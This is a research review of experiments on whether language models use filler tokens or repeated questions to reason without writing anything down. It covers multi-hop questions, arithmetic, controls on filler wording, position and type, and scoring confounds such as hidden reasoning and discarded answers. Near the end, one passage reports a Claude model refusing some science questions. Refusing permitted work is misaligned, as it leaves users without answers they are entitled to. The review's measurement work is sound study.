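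Results from successive OpenAI models give the capability reading some support. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gain nothing on the competition problems. GPT-5.2 gains 4.0 points from repeats and about half as much from filler, and GPT-6 Astra gains 12.4 points from filler. This is the order expected from Greenblatt's account, with repeats helping first and filler catching up.

### Questions that chain several facts

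In January 2026, Greenblatt tested models on multi-hop questions. One asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod, so the question has three hops. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly with filler and no written reasoning.

Guessing works poorly on this dataset, since always giving the most common answer to any type of question would score below 5%. The main difficulty for models is combining the facts without writing anything down. Claude Opus 4.5, at least, could recall the facts themselves. It was right 99.7% of the time when asked about each one separately, and it solved 96.8% of the full questions with written reasoning.

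A count to 300 helped a great deal:

| Model | 2 hops, no filler | 2 hops, filler | 3 hops, no filler | 3 hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

There is a small risk that unseen reasoning inflated Gemini's scores. But Claude Opus 4's two-hop score also nearly doubled, so the effect doesn't depend on Gemini. Opus 4 also did better on these questions than the newer Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 did better in maths.

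At four hops, every model scored at or near chance. For Gemini 3 Pro with filler, adding a third hop cut accuracy by a little under half. If a fourth had cut it by the same proportion, the model would still have answered about 19% of the questions correctly. The steeper fall suggests a limit on how many hops the model can chain, which is what we would expect if filler adds positions but no layers.

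The limit depends on how the model gets each fact. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables listing every possible answer for each hop, so that it only had to match entries rather than recall facts. With the question and tables repeated, it solved every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Scores also depend on how well the model knows the facts. Claude Opus 4 with filler scored 52% on a set of questions about better-known facts, against 31% on the main set. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower on the better-known facts, at 53% against 60%, possibly because it knows obscure award winners unusually well.

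Greenblatt asked models to add up to ten facts that they could look up independently, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land. Models added N facts more accurately than they chained N hops, and filler again helped substantially. Near misses were common in the longer sums. With six facts, Gemini 3 Pro came within 10 of the right total 75% of the time, even though the typical total was about 288.

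The theory of padding roughly predicts this, because separate positions could retrieve separate facts. But filler also has a large effect on two-hop questions, where the retrievals seem to be sequential, so it may also help the model finish a single retrieval in fewer layers.

### Gains in open models

Tests on closed models depend on what the provider's interface returns. Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two models whose weights anyone can download. They wrote four kinds of question and put five solved examples in each prompt. For the first kind, they dropped any fact that the model did not reliably know. The highest accuracies they report with filler, next to those without it, are:

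| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | the age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
| Sum of two facts | the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a recalled name | the last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | bec = 50; cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

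The equations also included irrelevant variables, and Kimi K2 got an easier version because it did poorly on the original. The gain on these equations was statistically significant at every filler length. DeepSeek V3's 3-point gain on sums of two facts is less convincing, particularly because it is the best result from several filler lengths. With counting as filler, 135 of DeepSeek's 1,500 answers (9%) changed from wrong to right, but enough others changed from right to wrong to shrink the net gain.

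Padding can still help a model that has been trained to reason in writing. Brauer and colleagues suppressed the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, which has had this training, and padding raised its score from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on the equations. Qwen 3 480B, a model of comparable size, improved only on the letter questions, from 43% to 47%.

### Thirteen models on arithmetic and multiplication

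Baherwani and colleagues made the widest comparison of filler on current models. They tested 13 models on 1,000 nested arithmetic problems, based on Greenblatt's, and on 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. Every prompt included ten examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Uplift | Multiplication, no filler | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
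| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | +7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | +0.1 | 98.5% | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% | +3.0 | 33.2% | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | −0.6 | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | −2.9 | 99.3% | −0.1 |
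| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% | +0.2 | 31.5% | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

An asterisk marks models whose interface does not accept an answer prefill, so discarded responses may have distorted their scores. One of these is Claude Opus 4.6, whose 30-point gain is the largest in the table.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are more reliable. Its arithmetic score rose from 45.8% to 57.0% here and from 46.8% to 58.7% in Greenblatt's test, a close replication by a separate team. Differences of 2 or 3 points are less reliable, because a score near 50% on 1,000 problems has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the models' answers also included some deliberate randomness.

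GPT-5.5 is a poor test of filler because it scored almost 100% without it. It missed only about two arithmetic problems in 1,000, and its rise to 100% on multiplication came from about 15 more correct answers. Gemini 3 Flash also had little room to improve on multiplication, but it had more on arithmetic, where it gained 10.7 points with filler. Stronger models will have to be tested on harder problems before a small gain can count as evidence that they do not use filler.

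Baherwani and colleagues also told two models to multiply numbers but reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Filler raised the share of odd products for which Claude Opus 4.5 replied "N/A" from 33.5% to 44.5%, and Claude multiplied as accurately as it did without filler on the problems it answered. Filler helped Claude little under stricter rules about remainders. Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the odd-number rule, but its multiplication became much less accurate, so it may just have used a shortcut. Claude's result is stronger evidence that filler helps, because Claude followed the extra rule more often without multiplying less accurately.

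### Why a model gains on one task and not another

With filler, DeepSeek V3 nearly doubled its score on Brauer and colleagues' equations, but its score on Greenblatt's generated arithmetic rose only from 16.7% to 18.0%, a difference well within what chance could produce. The later V3.2 also had mixed results, gaining 7.3 points on multiplication and losing 1.8 on nested arithmetic.

Filler may help only if a model can already do some of the task. Baherwani and colleagues propose this explanation for Qwen3.5-397B, which solved only 0.9% of the arithmetic problems when they ran it on their own machines and gained nothing from any type of filler. But low ability can't explain why DeepSeek V3.2 didn't improve either. It solved 34.5% of the arithmetic problems without filler, more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did improve.

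The structure of the tasks may matter more. A model can compute the parts of a long multiplication in parallel, but it must work through a nested expression largely from the inside out. None of the seven open models in the comparison gained more than 1.5 points on nested arithmetic, while four of them gained between 3 and 7 on multiplication. A limit on the number of sequential steps would produce this pattern. DeepSeek V3's success with the equations fits such a limit if the model can do four operations in a row but often cannot do five to seven. Claude Opus 4.5, which gains about equally on both tasks, would then have to fit more steps into its layers or use a less sequential method. This explanation is a conjecture, and the equations differ from the nested expressions in other ways.

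Some failures may be due to the type of padding rather than the model. A count to 100 did not improve Qwen3-235B's multiplication, but several other fillers did, and all 17 types that Baherwani and colleagues tried helped the model count the variables in a piece of code. In Greenblatt's test, the same model gained 4.2 points on the competition problems from repeats of the question and an insignificant 1.1 from filler. Both add token positions, but repeats also provide the question again, which might be easier for a weaker model to use.

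Scores also vary with how the model is hosted. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication when Baherwani and colleagues ran it themselves and 99.3% through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to outside hosts. That gap is larger than most of the gains in their comparison. A padded score is therefore comparable only with an unpadded score from the same set-up, and two studies of the same model can report different results and both be correct.

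### Whether the gains in maths come only from arithmetic

A competition problem usually requires an idea and then some calculation. Padding could raise the score by helping only with the calculation, even on problems that people find hard for other reasons. A model might find the right way to count the octopus's handcuffs and still get 7 × 5 × 3 wrong. Greenblatt regards it as an open question whether this explains the gain. The results are consistent with this explanation, since Claude Opus 4.5 gains about twice as much from filler on pure arithmetic as on the competition problems, many of which also involve a lot of arithmetic.

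Two results from Qwen3-235B, however, suggest that repeats help with more than calculation. Repeats raised its score on the competition problems from 31.6% to 35.8%, a highly significant gain, but did not improve its score on generated arithmetic at all, where one would expect some gain if they helped only with calculation. The generated expressions may be too hard for Qwen, though, and repeats could still have helped it with the shorter sums in the competition problems.

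GPT-6 Astra's results are stronger evidence against the arithmetic-only explanation. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model scored 100%, to the nearest per cent, on a separate 500-problem arithmetic benchmark without filler. It had little room to improve at arithmetic itself, yet filler still raised its competition maths score by 12.4 points. The arithmetic-only explanation could still hold if the model spends most of its layers working out what to calculate in a competition problem and has few left for the calculation, a shortage that filler might relieve.

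Padding also helps on tasks that involve no arithmetic. DeepSeek V3 gained 9 points on naming a letter in a chemical element or a capital city, which takes only recall and spelling. For competition maths, the direct test would be to group the problems by how much calculation they need and compare the gains. If padding still helps on problems that need almost no calculation, better arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

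## Experiments that change the wording, position and type of padding

A padded prompt is longer, but it often also includes a sentence about the filler and solved examples that contain filler. Either could act as a cue. Researchers have tested this by changing one feature of the prompt at a time.

### Telling the model about the filler

A commenter on *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* suspected that Greenblatt's description of the filler was itself the cue. To test this, the commenter proposed a prompt that calls the same numbers "distractor tokens" that give the model space to forget the problem.

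Greenblatt replied with new runs of Claude Opus 4.5 on the competition problems:

| What the prompt says about filler | Count to 300 in the prompt? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | 45.2% |
| Filler will follow and give extra space | no | 45.8% |
| Nothing | yes | 50.4% |
| "Distractor tokens" will follow | yes | 51.1% |
| Filler will follow and give extra space | yes | 51.1% |

Adding filler without explaining it raised the score by 5.2 points, or about 47 of the 907 problems. Announcing filler and then leaving it out raised the score by 0.6 points, or about five problems, which could easily be chance. The gain therefore depends on the filler, not on the sentence announcing it, at least for this model and these problems.

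That answers the objection as the commenter put it, but leaves two gaps. Greenblatt left the part about forgetting the problem out of the "distractor" prompt, and so never told the model that the filler would do harm. The filler itself may also be a cue, because a line that starts with "Filler:" and counts to 300 is unusual in a prompt, whether or not a sentence explains it.

Another commenter, who objected to lying to models, suggested a prompt that truthfully says filler will follow with some stated probability. Prompts with and without filler would then have the same wording, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from the filler.

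Baherwani and colleagues also found that explaining the filler, which was the word "pause" repeated after each question, made no difference to Opus 4.5's scores. The model solved 80.7% of four-digit multiplications when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) mentioned the filler and 80.8% when it did not. On nested arithmetic, it scored 52.5% with the mention and 51.7% without. Greenblatt's results with repeated questions also suggest that the explanation is unnecessary, since that prompt never mentions extra space and the repeats helped as much as filler did.

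Other models may be more sensitive to wording, which is a plausible reason why filler lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on one benchmark. One reader who reran some of Greenblatt's experiments got different results depending on whether the padding was in the system message or the user's message.

### Before or after the question

A cue should work on either side of the question, since the model sees it in both cases before answering. Baherwani and colleagues tested this on Opus 4.5 with the same "pause" filler and ten examples:

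| Filler | Multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
| After the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| After the question, written by the model itself | 82.0% | 53.5% |

Filler placed before the question raised the score by 1.6 points on one task and lowered it by 1.6 on the other. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so both changes are consistent with no effect. The same words placed after the question raised the scores on the two tasks by 8.9 and 6.7 points.

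This comparison changes the apparent speaker as well as the position of the filler. Baherwani and colleagues put filler that follows a question at the start of the model's own reply, but filler that comes before the question can't go there. Brauer and colleagues kept the speaker the same by putting both the question and the filler in the user's message, and they also found no improvement from filler before the question.

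These results count heavily against the idea that padding works as a simple cue. They also count against the idea that filler anywhere in the prompt puts the model into a generally better state, but they don't rule it out. The model may give more weight to recent text when it answers, so filler just before the answer would change its state more than filler further back. Shi and colleagues found gains from padding before the question in smaller models that could write out their working, so the rule about position does not hold everywhere.

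This pattern would appear if the model used the filler for computation specific to the question. It would also appear if simply having a gap between the question and the answer helped, but the uplift grows steadily with longer filler, which is evidence against that explanation.

The last row of the table shows that Opus 4.5 gained at least as much when it wrote the pauses itself. This suggests that the gain does not come from researchers inserting text that the model would not normally have produced into its reply. Brauer and colleagues also found a gain when Kimi K2.5 wrote the filler itself. Its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. However, Kimi wrote the filler as instructed in only 71% of attempts, and those attempts may differ from the rest.

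### Dots, counting and lorem ipsum

Greenblatt found that the type of filler made almost no difference to Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems. Accuracy was 50% with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, the garbled Latin that printers use as a placeholder, and about the same with a count to 300. The results should have differed if the content of the filler was the cue, because a count might suggest arithmetic or orderly steps, while lorem ipsum does not.

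Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 types of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, digits of pi, animal names, US states and random strings. They adjusted the number of words so that each sequence had about the same number of tokens. With ten examples in the prompt, almost every type raised Opus 4.5's accuracy and none lowered it. Counting helped most, while random strings helped with nested arithmetic but not with multiplication. So many kinds of text can produce the uplift, but its size depends on more than the number of positions the filler adds.

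Brauer and colleagues compared ordered filler with scrambled filler. An alphabet in random order has the same letters as one in the usual order, and neither contains information about the question. On questions that require adding a number to one recalled fact, dots, counting and the ordered alphabet all helped DeepSeek V3 about equally. Scrambled counts and scrambled alphabets levelled off about 10% lower, still well above the unpadded score. Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler must not be disruptive, but that its specific content doesn't matter.

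This fits the idea that extra positions help and strange text does some harm. It does not fit a suggestion by a commenter on *llms are mostly not helped by filler tokens* that filler helps *because* it is strange, since a scrambled alphabet is stranger than an ordered one and should then have helped more. However, the commenter was discussing GPT-4 and may still be right about that model.

Even the order of two fillers can matter. On a task that asks how many variables a piece of code assigns, animal names helped Qwen3-235B a lot and Fibonacci numbers helped it a little. Baherwani and colleagues then combined 50 tokens of each into one filler. Putting the animal names first kept most of the benefit of using them alone. Putting the Fibonacci numbers first did worse than using only Fibonacci numbers, even though half the tokens were animal names.

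The first filler positions after the question therefore seem to matter most. This is hard to explain with the attention mechanism that Shi and colleagues describe, at least in its simplest form, because filler there shifts the model's state by roughly the average of the filler's values, which should be about the same in either order. The result is compatible with question-specific computation if that computation has to start as soon as the question ends, but it does not follow from that explanation alone.

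### Fillers that change sides when the prompt has examples

On Qwen3-235B, the effect of each filler type also depends on how many solved examples precede the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested all 17 types on four-digit multiplication. Without examples, many types, including random numbers and digits of pi, lowered accuracy. With five or ten examples, the types that had lowered accuracy most gave the best scores, while those that had raised it most tended to lower it. Baherwani and colleagues call this a type inversion.

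They measure how much the type matters with the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the uplift across types ÷ |mean uplift across types|.

In one setting with ten examples, all 17 types of padding raised accuracy, by 2.1 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.2. A low CV means that all types help about equally, as we would expect if only the number of extra positions mattered.

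The measure becomes unstable when the mean uplift is close to zero, because it then divides by a very small number. The results for filler of about 100 tokens show the problem:

| Solved examples | Mean uplift (points) | Standard deviation (points) | CV | Types that helped | Types that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | +1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 12 | 5 |
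| 20 | +0.1 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 9 | 8 |

With 20 examples the types of filler differ slightly less than with two, but the CV is nine times as high because the mean has shrunk to 0.1 points. Baherwani and colleagues say they interpret the CV only where the mean is clearly different from zero. The standard deviation is a better guide here. It falls from 5.2 points without examples to about 1 point with them, so the choice of filler matters much more when the prompt contains no examples.

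The finding that fillers which hurt scores without examples become the best ones with examples may be mostly noise. In later experiments, the same team measured the effect of random numbers with ten examples five times, and the gain ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 points. Digits of pi, which had helped with ten examples in the original comparison, scored 69.8% in a later run, against 70.3% without filler. There is still good evidence that harmful fillers stop being harmful once the prompt contains examples.

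A cue with a fixed meaning can't easily explain any of these results, because it should push accuracy in the same direction with and without examples. Distribution shift explains more of them. Random digits just before a numerical answer are unusual, and a model might confuse them with the numbers in the problem. Ten examples containing the same digits make it clear that they are irrelevant. This would explain why the harm disappears, but not why the fillers that did worst without examples do better than the others with them. Question-specific computation also remains possible, because the filler positions could be equally useful in both settings, with the harm hiding their benefit when there are no examples.

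A larger Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B, is far more sensitive to the type of filler. Lists of animals or colours cut its multiplication score from 90.6% to almost zero, but largely because it stopped using the short answer format.

### Repeats as a substitute for examples

If padding supplies some of the familiarity with the task that solved examples give, it should help most when the prompt has no examples.

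Repeating the question can raise scores even when the prompt contains no examples. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, repeats without examples raised Opus 4.5's score on sums of two facts by 20 points, to 84.7%, and adding examples raised it by only one more point. Claude Sonnet 4 gained about as much from repeats without examples, and it scored higher with repeats alone than with repeats and examples together.

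If repeats only gave the model more room to compute, adding examples should raise the score further. Examples add very little, so part of the 20-point gain from repeats probably comes from making the model more familiar with the task, as examples do. Alternatively, the remaining 15% of questions may be too hard for the model to answer immediately, however good the prompt is. Examples would then add little to repeats even if the two worked in different ways.

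A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offered two explanations for why repeats help with multi-hop questions. Repeats might make the task more salient, which would be a cue effect and would explain why examples can replace them. Or the model might make many unreliable attempts in parallel, with the right answer coming up more often than any single wrong one. That would be question-specific computation, which makes it less obvious why examples can replace repeats.

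Filler interacts with examples differently, at least on Qwen3-235B. In one of the settings that Baherwani and colleagues tested, the average uplift over the 17 types was:

| Solved examples | Mean uplift (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 |
| 1 | +2.1 |
| 2 | +3.0 |
| 10 | +2.1 |
| 20 | +1.4 |

If filler were a substitute for examples, it would have helped most in the first row, where the prompt had no examples, but it did harm there. The model seems to need at least one example before it can handle meaningless text in the middle of a prompt. Filler's benefit does shrink from two examples to 20, which fits partial substitution, but it would also shrink if the examples had left fewer problems for filler to fix.

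Greenblatt's uplift of 5.8 points on competition problems comes from prompts that already contain ten solved problems of the same kind, so unfamiliarity with the task or the answer format is unlikely to be the cause. Some of the gain could still come from the model being unfamiliar with text that jumps straight from question to answer. The examples in an unpadded prompt can't make up for the missing text in between, because they all leave it out too.

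### Padding of equal length

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) compared a second copy of the prompt with a row of periods of the same length in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, to separate the effect of extra tokens from that of seeing the question again. They tested seven models from early 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and asked them not to reason.

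The second copy significantly raised scores in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly lowered them in none. The threshold for significance was a lenient 10%, but chance alone would have produced only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. Padding with periods did not raise scores.

In one of their tasks, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21.3% of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.3% with two. The names come before the question, so the model can't use the question while processing the first list. When it processes the second list, it can attend to the question in the first copy. For the same reason, repeating the prompt helped more on multiple-choice tests when the answer options came before the question.

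Repeats can therefore help for reasons unrelated to the number of positions, so a gain from repeats is weaker evidence that models compute over meaningless text than a gain from filler is. It is harder to tell why the periods didn't help. DeepSeek V3 gained from dots in the experiments by Brauer and colleagues, who used different tasks and put dots in five solved examples. Leviathan and colleagues followed the periods with an instruction to ignore them as irrelevant. Their test also didn't force an immediate answer, so a model could write a few words of working with or without padding.

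Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, put the padding inside the question. They wanted to know why a single irrelevant sentence can make models fail at school word problems, and for comparison they needed problems that were longer but no harder. They started from GSM-Symbolic, a collection that generates many versions of each problem from a template by changing the names and numbers, and added one clause to each problem. Llama-3.3-70B scored as follows, with no solved examples in the prompt:

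| Dataset | Added clause | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | none | 24.1% | 95.0% |
| padded-Symbolic | neutral, no digits, as long as a clause that would add a step | 23.7% | 93.4% |
| GSM-Filler-DF | neutral, no digits, as long as the distracting clause | 23.7% | 94.1% |
| GSM-Filler | neutral, with the numbers from the distracting clause | 17.4% | 89.8% |
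| GSM-NoOp | distracting but irrelevant, with numbers | 14.0% | 78.0% |

Qu and Gomes added phrases such as "indeed" and "as noted" to the shorter version to make the two versions the same length. The clauses vary with the problem, so they are padding rather than filler, despite the name GSM-Filler.

Adding a neutral clause without digits lowered scores on direct answers by half a point or less in Llama and in two smaller models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B. This makes it less likely that a longer prompt is enough to improve a model's general state.

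It provides much less evidence about question-specific computation. The clause adds only one sentence, whereas a count to 300 adds hundreds of tokens, and the clause's token positions can't attend to the parts of the problem that come after it. All three models are also much smaller than DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, the open models in which Brauer and colleagues found clear gains.

Adding a neutral clause with digits lowered Llama's score by 6.7 points on direct answers and by 5.2 points even when it could write out its reasoning. Random numbers and digits of pi also lowered Qwen3-235B's scores when the prompt had no examples. Both models may have treated the irrelevant numbers as part of the problem. Counting filler also consists of digits, so the gain from it may understate the benefit of the extra positions. For Opus 4.5 with ten examples, any harm from the digits must be small, because a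 count to 300 did as well on the competition problems as lorem ipsum, which contains no digits.

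## Scoring faults: unseen reasoning, discarded answers and broken formats

Changing the wording, position or type of filler can rule out a cue, but only if the scores are right. A model in an immediate-answer test may reason in writing anyway, or give the right answer in a form that the grading program rejects. How the researcher handles such responses can change the measured uplift by more than ten points.

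### How discarding answers raises a score

When Baherwani and colleagues asked models to write a count before answering nested arithmetic problems, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning in 61% of outputs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 90%. The researchers discarded these outputs, which probably came mostly from the harder problems.

An invented example shows how large this selection effect can be. A test has 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. When the model answers immediately, it solves 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones, with or without filler. With filler, however, it writes out its reasoning on 10 easy problems and 40 hard ones.

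| Condition | Easy problems counted | Hard problems counted | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 50 | 50 | 40 + 10 | 50% |
| Filler, written reasoning discarded | 40 | 10 | 32 + 2 | 68% |
| Filler, written reasoning marked wrong | 50 | 50 | 32 + 2 | 34% |

Discarding the 50 responses makes filler appear to raise the score by 18 points, although it does nothing for the model's immediate answers. Marking those responses wrong makes filler appear to lower the score by 16 points, which is equally false. On the 50 remaining problems, the model would also have scored 68% without filler, so comparing scores on only those problems would correctly show no uplift.

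### What an answer prefill changes

An answer prefill largely prevents this, because the model continues directly from the prefilled text, as Anthropic explains in its developer documentation.

With the prefill, Opus 4.5 reasoned in only 0.3% of its outputs, and its arithmetic score with filler was 57.0%, compared with 67.4% without the prefill. This reduces the gain over the unpadded score of 45.8% from 21.6 points to 11.2, so nearly half of the apparent gain came from discarding answers. The discarded problems also appear to have been harder. If Opus 4.5 would have solved 57% of all 1,000 problems by answering at once, it would have solved about half of the discarded ones, compared with two thirds of those that remained.

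The interface for Opus 4.6 does not accept a prefill, so this safeguard does not apply to its 30-point gain on arithmetic. The standard errors that Baherwani and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how many answers they kept. For a score p based on n answers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The padded score of 91.7% has a standard error of 3.1 points, which implies that about 80 of 1,000 answers were kept. The unpadded score of 61.7% has a standard error of 2.4 points, which implies about 410.

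Both scores therefore leave out most of the problems, and not the same ones. The padded score would be about 7% if all the missing answers were wrong and about 99% if all were right, while the unpadded score would range from 25% to 84%. These ranges overlap so much that the arithmetic results alone don't establish whether filler helped Opus 4.6. In another configuration, the model reasoned in 68% of its outputs instead of 90%, and it scored 80.8%. The score would probably be lower still if the model never reasoned in writing.

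Even so, Opus 4.6 may well benefit from filler. Filler raised its score on four-digit multiplication by 7.1 points, and the standard errors imply that Baherwani and colleagues kept nearly every answer. GPT-5.2's 3-point gain on arithmetic is more doubtful, because they seem to have kept nearly all the unpadded answers but only about half of the padded ones.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt prefilled the start of the reply only for Anthropic's models. For other companies' models, the user's message ended with "Answer:", which encourages an immediate answer but doesn't force one. The Claude results are therefore better protected against reasoning before the answer than the GPT, Gemini or DeepSeek results.

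### Reasoning that the interface does not return

Some models reason in separate text before the visible reply. Google says in its developer guide that users cannot turn this off for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash has a "minimal" setting, but it may still reason briefly on complex tasks. This casts some doubt on the model's 10.7-point gain on nested arithmetic in the comparison by Baherwani and colleagues, even though its interface accepts a prefill.

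Greenblatt needed a workaround to test Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on multi-hop questions. As *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes, it had four parts:

- a prefill, sent through OpenRouter
- 20 solved examples in the prompt, which made the models much less likely to reason
- a limit of 20 tokens on the output
- a rule that any response returned with reasoning counted as wrong

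The workaround's unusual prompt may lower the scores, but if OpenRouter sometimes fails to return reasoning that took place, the scores are too high. Greenblatt put the chance that unreturned reasoning seriously inflated Gemini 3 Pro's results at a little under 10%.

The four-hop questions are good evidence against unseen reasoning. With written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved more than 95% of the questions at every number of hops, and Gemini 3 Pro should be able to do something similar. Filler raised Gemini's two-hop score by 14 points and its three-hop score by 16. If unseen reasoning had caused those gains, Gemini must have used it in at least that share of responses, and it should have solved a similar share of the four-hop questions. But it scored near chance on them. Greenblatt also tried a limit much higher than 20 tokens and the scores barely changed, which suggests that the lower limit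 wasn't keeping unseen reasoning too short to solve four hops.

An empty reasoning field is much weaker evidence. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, any response from that model can begin with reasoning blocks, which the interface returns without their text by default. A researcher who looks only for visible reasoning would miss them.

Token counts are a better but imperfect check. Google returns only summaries of Gemini's reasoning but reports the number of tokens in the full version. The AI company Nous Research found in *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* that such counts were often unreliable. For Claude models, the count covered only a transcribed version of the reasoning, while some other models' reasoning counts were larger than their entire output, so Nous Research relied mainly on the total number of output tokens. In an immediate-answer test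 that total should be very small, so even brief reasoning ought to show up. The finding that GPT-6 Astra used no hidden reasoning in 71,000 responses also depends on what OpenAI's interface reports.

### Padding that breaks the answer format

A wrong format can make a capable model look incapable. For example, animal names cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 90.6% to zero. A count in words ("one two three") lowered the score by 89.8 points, while the same count in digits lowered it by only 1.4 points.

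Baherwani and colleagues mixed animal names into a sequence of Fibonacci numbers. When animal names made up just a quarter of the mixture, the model stopped giving short answers and wrote extremely long outputs until the server timed out.

Format may also explain why Qwen3.5-397B scored 0% on multiplication when the prompt had no examples. Ten solved examples can hardly teach a model four-digit multiplication, so it seems more likely that they taught it how to present the answer. Baherwani and colleagues instead take the score to mean that the model could not do the task without examples.

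If examples can raise a score by 90 points in this way, padding might produce a smaller gain the same way. Suppose a model finds the right answer to 60% of problems, but the grader rejects the format of 10% of its responses to unpadded prompts and 2% of its responses to padded ones. If the grader rejects right and wrong answers equally often, the model scores 54% without padding and about 59% with it. The 5-point gain would look like better reasoning, although the model found no more right answers than before.

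Something like this may have happened with Gemini 3 Pro. One of Greenblatt's datasets asks for the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two facts. Without filler, the model very often gave invalid responses to these questions, which count as wrong, so filler could raise the score just by making valid responses more common. The question about Euler's age and the faces of a cube is of this type, so the rise in its score from 20% to 80% may overstate how much filler improved the model's reasoning.

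In a separate check on that question, Greenblatt drew new responses until the model answered without reasoning, and all eight answers were correct. Resampling keeps the hard question in the test, so it avoids the usual selection effect, but it could still favour attempts in which the model already had an answer and so had less need to reason. The check shows that Gemini 3 Pro could answer the question without visible reasoning, but not how much the filler contributed.

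Scoring can also hide a gain if filler makes more responses invalid. This may be why filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on generated arithmetic by 21 points. If about 40% of its responses became invalid, and the problems affected were no easier or harder than the rest, that would explain the whole drop without any change in the model's ability.

Format errors probably don't explain Opus 4.5's gain on the competition problems. For them to do so, at least 53 of its 907 answers to unpadded prompts would have to have been correct but unreadable to the grader. That is unlikely because the reply already begins with "Answer:" and the prompt contains ten answers in the required form.

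### The same model on different servers

Qwen3.5-397B scored 8.7 points higher on multiplication through OpenRouter than on the researchers' own machines. Running the unpadded prompts on those machines and the padded prompts through OpenRouter would produce a false uplift of that size.

Scores can also shift between experiments by the same team. With no examples or filler, Qwen3-235B solved 57.3% of four-digit multiplications in one experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, but only 40% to 42% in another series of runs. Counting raised the score by 3.6 points in the first experiment and by 5 to 9 points in the second. Comparing a padded score from the second with the unpadded score from the first would still make padding look harmful.

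Measuring the gain from filler within one set-up avoids this problem. Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped their open models both through an online interface and on their own machines, where they ran versions compressed to four bits per weight. The gain therefore does not depend on one provider's way of running the models.

### Checks for a padding experiment

The most important check is to account for every response. Researchers should report the number of invalid responses separately for padded and unpadded prompts, then recalculate the gain, counting the invalid ones first as wrong and then as right. If padded prompts still score higher when their invalid responses count as wrong and those from unpadded prompts count as right, discarded answers cannot explain the gain.

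Scores on other tests can also depend heavily on how invalid responses are treated. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from the model evaluator Vals AI for Claude Fable 5, a model that refuses some science questions. Its score on GPQA Diamond was 93.18% when another Claude model answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

In a test by Brauer and colleagues where Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler, the model skipped the filler in 21% of 1,300 attempts, wrote the wrong number of dots in 7% and reasoned openly in 1%, which left 927 valid responses. Discarding the other attempts probably did not create the 17-point gain, because Kimi gained a similar 15 points in a separate run where the researchers supplied the filler and an empty reasoning section.

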